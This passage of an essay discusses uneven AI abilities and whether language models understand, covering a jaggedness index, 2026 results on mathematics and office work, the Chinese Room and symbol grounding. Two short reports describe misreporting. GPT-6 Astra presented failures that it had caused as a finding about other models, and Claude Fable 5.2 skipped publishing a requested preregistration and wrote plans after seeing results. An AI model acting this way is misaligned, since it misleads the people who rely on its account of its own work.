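*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ.

They limit *z* to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the *z* values across all *N* tasks:

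*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²].

A model scores zero if its lead over people, or its deficit, is the same on every task. People are uneven too, but the measure compares the model with people on each task, so it only counts unevenness that people don't share.

The worked example has two tasks. On a mathematics competition, people average 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its *z* is 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, people average 64.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 22.8. The model scored 41, so its *z* is −1.02. With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the *z* values, or 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro the *z* values are 2.29 and 0.47, and *J* falls to 0.91. The newer model did better on both tasks, but it improved more on ARC-AGI-1, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored below the human average.

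This is only an illustration, but it shows how the index can mislead. A model with full marks on both tests would have *z* values of 2.50 and 1.57 and a *J* of 0.47. It would look smoother partly because the tests don't allow a higher score. The choice of tasks matters even more. Almost everyone can count a dog's legs, so people's scores have a tiny standard deviation. If people averaged 98 per cent with a standard deviation of 4, a model that scored 50 per cent would be 12 standard deviations below them, and its *z* value would be set to the minimum of −3. Including a few tasks that cause such errors could make any model look very jagged, even if it might otherwise look smooth.

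Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that it may be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself the abilities it lacks.

### Theorems and office work

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. About two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so recall can't explain that success. Whatever these systems lack, they can find arguments that generations of mathematicians missed.

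In the same month, the research group Epoch AI got a very different result when it gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

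*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment from the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. GPT-6 Astra gave them too little room to write, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This resembles the car wash error. An experiment on what a model can do has the unstated requirement that the model be able to finish its answer, and GPT-6 Astra could surely have explained that if asked.

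However, a task counted as a success only if the work met every requirement for a human employee, and such strict rules produce low figures even for good work. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model has an 84 per cent chance of meeting each, it will meet all of them only 3 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model on another test of office work, fully solved 3 per cent of its tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models in that test missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources.

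Most of the evidence on silly errors in the models of autumn 2026 is anecdotal, and it conflicts. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick writes that the unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". His examples are mostly lapses of judgment. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a promising economics paper that ran to 182 pages because it added an analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. He had also told it to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a method before seeing the results. It did not make its plans public, and it wrote some of them after earlier results were in. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to recognize what the user wants, a weakness he had thought was in the past. If he is right,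 errors that have faded can return in newer models.

The ARC Prize Foundation explains this pattern by arguing that current models reason well where they have enough knowledge of a field and where training can check answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, since models know the field well and a computer can verify a proof. Nobody can automatically check whether a paper is too long, or whether a study's plan serves its purpose. Epoch's results fit this explanation, since the models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that call for judgment. But the explanation may exaggerate how closely ability follows training. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic reports Claude Fable 5.2 got substantially better at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never been explicitly trained for.

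When newer models overlook the purpose of preregistration, they make an error similar to that of earlier models, which overlooked that the car had to be at the car wash. Someone who thinks the models lack understanding could say that this is the same failure. But the new errors occur in work that takes people months, and human researchers also write plans after seeing their results. If any future mistake can count as the same failure, no amount of progress could show that it had gone. A fairer test would name in advance the tasks that the next models will fail. Epoch's tasks could be used for this, and the group has already dropped one of them, a basic charting job, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

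## Arguments from failure to a lack of understanding

People often conclude directly from a machine's mistakes that it lacks understanding. Saba (2024), in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, gave language models short pieces of text, asked what they had understood, and concluded that they do not truly understand language beyond very superficial inferences. Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, describes a Tesla that kept braking at one spot because its vision system mistook a sheriff's stop sign on a billboard for a real one. She calls this a failure of understanding because the car recognised the sign but not its context.

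Both arguments have roughly this form:

1. Whoever understands X applies X reliably.
2. This system does not apply X reliably.
3. Therefore, this system does not understand X.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Experiments with altered pictures and car washes provide evidence about the second premise. The first premise is a claim about what understanding is, so testing a machine can't establish it.

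### Whether understanding requires reliability

Whether the argument works depends on what "reliably" means. If it means never making a mistake, the first premise implies that a native speaker who once says "swimmed" doesn't understand the past tense. If it means being right most of the time, the first premise is plausible, but a few errors don't establish the second. We can't tell from one billboard how the Tesla did at real stop signs. The argument is tempting partly because it is easy to accept the first premise in the lenient sense and the second in the strict one.

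Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem with knowledge in *Defining Knowledge*. When questioned, the language model Llama-3 answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. Llama-3 does not know that platypuses are mammals under a strict definition of knowledge, which requires a belief to fit with everything else the believer accepts. It does know this under a looser definition, which requires only that the belief usually leads to correct conclusions about relevant matters. The strict definition would probably deny this knowledge to many people too, since plenty of those who have learned that a platypus is a mammal would still say that mammals don't lay eggs.

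An idealisation that helps a person understand can also cause errors. Physics teachers explain motion with frictionless planes, and a pupil who applies the lesson to a real slope will get the wrong speed. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers disagree about whether the false part of such an idealisation contributes to understanding or only the true part. On either view, EQUATION's neglect of air resistance makes it somewhat less accurate but doesn't show that it fails to capture how distance depends on time.

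Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a system may also have the competence and still fail because something else interferes. We could repair the first premise by adding "unless something else interferes", but the second premise would then have to include the claim that nothing interfered, which a list of wrong answers can't establish. With the five-legged dogs, researchers had to use worked examples and examine the inside of a network to learn that some models had more of the ability than their answers suggested.

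*Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding in terms of answering questions across a chosen range, which makes something like the first premise true by definition. But any interesting range contains far too many questions to ask. Explanations help, because a good explanation in effect answers many similar questions that nobody has asked. By the same reasoning, a bad explanation should be stronger evidence of a lack of understanding than a bad answer. A chatbot that answers "walk" may have slipped, but one that adds that walking saves fuel has probably overlooked what the trip is for. This reasoning works only if the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added numbers did not.

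### How much a single error should count

An argument from failure can still be a good one if it claims only that errors make understanding less likely. Let U mean that a system understands X, and let E mean that it makes a certain error. By Bayes' theorem,

P(U | E) / P(not U | E) = [P(U) / P(not U)] × [P(E | U) / P(E | not U)].

The left side is the odds that the system understands X, given the error. It equals the odds before the error times the likelihood ratio, which is how often systems that understand X make this error divided by how often systems that don't understand X make it.

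Suppose we initially think a system is as likely to understand X as not, and that systems that don't understand X get a certain question wrong 90 per cent of the time. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| How often systems that understand X get the question wrong | Probability that the system understands X, after one wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 40% |

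The wrong answer is the same in every row, but it is nearly decisive evidence against understanding in the top row and weak evidence in the bottom one. A right answer would be stronger evidence there. It would raise the probability of understanding from 50 to 80 per cent, because 40 per cent of systems with understanding would give it, compared with 10 per cent of those without.

To use the formula, we need to know how often a system that understood X would make the error. One way to estimate this is to look at how often people make it. People almost never miscount the legs of a five-legged dog, but 28.5 per cent of Rapidata's respondents chose to walk to the car wash, and presumably nearly all of them know what a car wash is. Miscounting the legs therefore seems to be much stronger evidence against understanding than choosing to walk. But this assumes that a machine that understood would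 make the same errors as people. A system that receives words as tokens could understand "strawberry" perfectly well and still miscount its letters most of the time. People who agree about everything a system did can therefore still disagree about how often it would make the error if it understood.

Repeated errors are also weaker evidence against understanding than they seem. With the numbers in the bottom row, ten independent errors would cut the probability of understanding to below 2 per cent. But ten wrong answers to the same question usually have the same cause, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

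Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. Suppose a system understands X and gets 2 per cent of questions about it wrong. Someone who tries 100 questions then has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one error to post online. Such a post is therefore nearly as likely to appear if the system understands X as if it doesn't.

### The Chinese Room

Some arguments against machine understanding do not depend on errors. The best known is the Chinese Room, from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The programs could work out that he did not eat it, although the story never mentions this. Supporters said that such a program literally understood the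 story.

Searle imagines that someone locks him in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching some symbols with others. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a computer running the same program has nothing that he doesn't have. He insists that the computer's understanding is zero, like an adding machine's, rather than partial.

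Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, so no test score could refute him. The philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead" also talks flawlessly, by looking up each reply in a giant table of all possible conversations. It is a much larger version of LOOK-UP, and it leaves open whether a better program could understand. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not Blockheads, since they write things that were not in their training text and can memorise only a limited amount. That doesn't answer Searle, whose argument applies to every program.

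Critics often reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese, so the system, as a part of him, couldn't understand it either. That inference is weak, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as a heavy machine can have light screws. Searle's better point is that the only reason to credit the memorised system with understanding is that it passes the test, and whether passing is enough is the question in dispute. Neither Searle nor his critics have settled whether the system understands.

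Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replies that the camera would only send the man more symbols. Others proposed a program that copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle compares it to a man opening and closing valves in water pipes connected in the same pattern as the nerve cells. He argues that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they would copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding.

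He doesn't think this power is unique to brains, and he accepts that a machine might have it, since he regards people as machines of a kind. But he leaves it to future science to discover what the power is. Until we know, we can't check whether a given computer has it. His argument is therefore stronger as an objection to the claim that the right program guarantees understanding than as a reason to think that a particular computer lacks understanding.

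### The octopus and the dictionary

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could come to mean anything to the system that uses them. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would go from one string of unknown characters to another without ever reaching a meaning. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He answered that some basic words have to connect directly to what the senses detect. A person who has grounded "horse" and "stripes" can then learn "zebra" from a description.

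Bender and Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It can manage small talk, and when the other speaker describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can reply with the sort of praise that followed earlier inventions. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

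The bear example seems to turn this into an argument from failure. As a prediction about language models, it has held up poorly, because today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that people have written a lot about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Their conclusion depends on their definition of meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends. They argue that even when the octopus's praise satisfies the inventor, she is the one who gives it meaning.

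*Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) describes another of Bender's thought experiments, in which a person who knows no Thai spends unlimited time in a library of Thai books. The person might learn enough patterns to give some answers, but would never understand Thai.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé offer a recent version of the grounding argument in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that the people who wrote the training text had seen snow or visited Paris, so their sentences already had meaning. Language models, on this account, use that meaning without connecting words to the world themselves, so they get around the grounding problem instead of solving it. The researchers regard hallucinations as a built-in consequence of this, but they think that even if a model never hallucinated, its meaning would still come from people.

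Searle, Bender and Koller, and Floridi and his colleagues, then, use errors to illustrate a conclusion they reached by other means, and in their view a system's success would not refute it. The Harvard Gazette recounts an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that makes the same point about pictures. An ant crawling in sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has made a picture of Churchill, because it knows nothing about him, and a better likeness wouldn't change their minds.

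One way to resist these arguments is to deny that meaning requires contact with the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, which a model could learn from text. This fits many words, such as "unicorn" and "square root", which people understand although nobody has seen a unicorn or touched a square root. Floridi and colleagues reply that human concepts have their roles partly because of human senses and social practices, so a model that copies those roles has only an imitation of their meaning. This fairly describes how people got their concepts, but it doesn't establish that there is no other way to get them.

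In another reply, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept that contact with the world matters but see more of it in language models. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and consider the ability to refer to particular things in the world central. They suggest that models may acquire this ability when they are shaped by people's feedback on their answers. Floridi and colleagues answer that any such connection still depends on people.

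They apply similar reasoning to robots and to models that process images, because these receive digital representations and lack the rich contact with the world that people have. That seems too strong. When a person sees or touches snow, the brain also receives only signals, from nerves in the eyes and skin. If those signals can ground the person's word "snow", we need a reason why signals from a camera could never ground a model's.

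Millière and Buckner also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the mistake of arguing that because developers trained a model to predict text, predicting text is all it does. Their warning is a good answer to anyone who calls language models mere statistics, but not to Searle, whose argument applies whatever the program does.

### Four positions

Bender is the best-known defender of the view that language models comprehend nothing. She and her colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" in 2021, because they combine patterns from their training text by chance, without reference to meaning. Mitchell places Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning on the same side. They argued in 2022 that no system that learns only from language could approach human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Their claim is narrower than Bender's, since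 a system could fall far short of human intelligence and still understand something. It also doesn't cover models trained on images or on the results of their own actions.

Mitchell herself takes a more cautious position in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). She argues that if language models have internal models of the world, these are not like ours. One reason she gives is that people have bodies, curiosity and a concern for the consequences of their actions. The other is that language models fail in bizarre and unpredictable ways, and may answer a question perfectly in one wording and badly in another that means the same to a person.

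These errors support this conclusion better than they support Saba's. A system that comprehended things as people do would be very unlikely to make an error that no person would make, so such errors are strong evidence against humanlike comprehension. They are much weaker evidence against other kinds of comprehension, which might well fail where ours doesn't.

Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever think that language models do understand. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued on the television programme *60 Minutes* in 2023 that predicting the next word accurately requires understanding the sentence. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the same year that text is "a projection of the world", so a network that learns to predict text learns about the world and the people in it. But in late 2025 he also said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a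 very fundamental problem.

The argument from prediction is weakest where it infers a good model from good predictions. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without applying a consistent law of gravity. Mitchell accepted in 2023 that a small network had learned a usable model of an Othello board, but saw a "chasm" between that and a model of the real world and its inhabitants.

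Pluralists think the question has to be made more precise, as Chen and colleagues recommend, before anyone can answer it. Mitchell has some sympathy with this. In a summary of her 2023 paper with David Krakauer, the Santa Fe Institute gives the example that ChatGPT can use the word "tickle" in a sentence but can't feel the sensation, and quotes her as saying that researchers need a new vocabulary. A pluralist can say that ChatGPT understands how the word works but lacks the experience, and then ask which of these matters for the purpose at hand. Searle would not accept this compromise, because although he agreed that understanding comes in kinds and degrees, he thought computers have none of any kind.

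The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for skilled behaviour that involves no grasp of the reasons behind it. Termites build elaborate mounds, though no termite has a plan of the mound, and a pocket calculator adds without any idea what numbers are. The phrase supports Bender less than it may seem to, because Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and that enough competences of the right kinds add up to it. He didn't think of it as a separate ingredient that a competent system either has or lacks. On his view, neither one impressive skill nor one missing skill is good evidence of whether a system comprehends.

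### What researchers believe

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language software, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Of these, 51 per cent agreed that some model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. For models that also learn from images or other sources, 67 per cent agreed. In the United States, 61 per cent agreed with the text-only statement, compared with 31 per cent in Europe.

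These answers were about possible models, not those that existed in 2022, and Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined. Only 36 per cent of the researchers surveyed thought that text-only tests could measure understanding. Some of them must therefore believe that a model could gain understanding from text, but that text-only tests could not measure it.

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers from several fields about the systems that existed at the time (*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, 2025). From a list of 13 features, 36 per cent chose language understanding as one that current systems lacked. Højer and colleagues interpret this as a change from the even split of 2022. But the 2022 question was about what is possible, and respondents who left a feature unticked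 did not necessarily believe that the systems have it. For example, 47 per cent did not tick embodiment, although ChatGPT has no body.

About 71 per cent of these researchers did not consider current systems intelligent. The share was 77 per cent among senior researchers, but about 56 per cent of students considered the systems intelligent. When the researchers judged which of several animals and machines were intelligent, language-model chatbots came between ants and amoebas. Many of the researchers seem to treat understanding and intelligence as separate, since only 57 per cent counted language understanding as relevant to intelligence.

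Fierro and colleagues asked philosophers and computer scientists whether language models know things. Among the philosophers, 54 per cent said no and 11 per cent said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent saying yes. Asked whether language models could know things in theory, 55 per cent of the computer scientists said yes, compared with 24 per cent of the philosophers. The two groups also favoured different definitions of knowledge. About half of the computer scientists agreed that a true belief is enough for knowledge, while about half of the philosophers disagreed.
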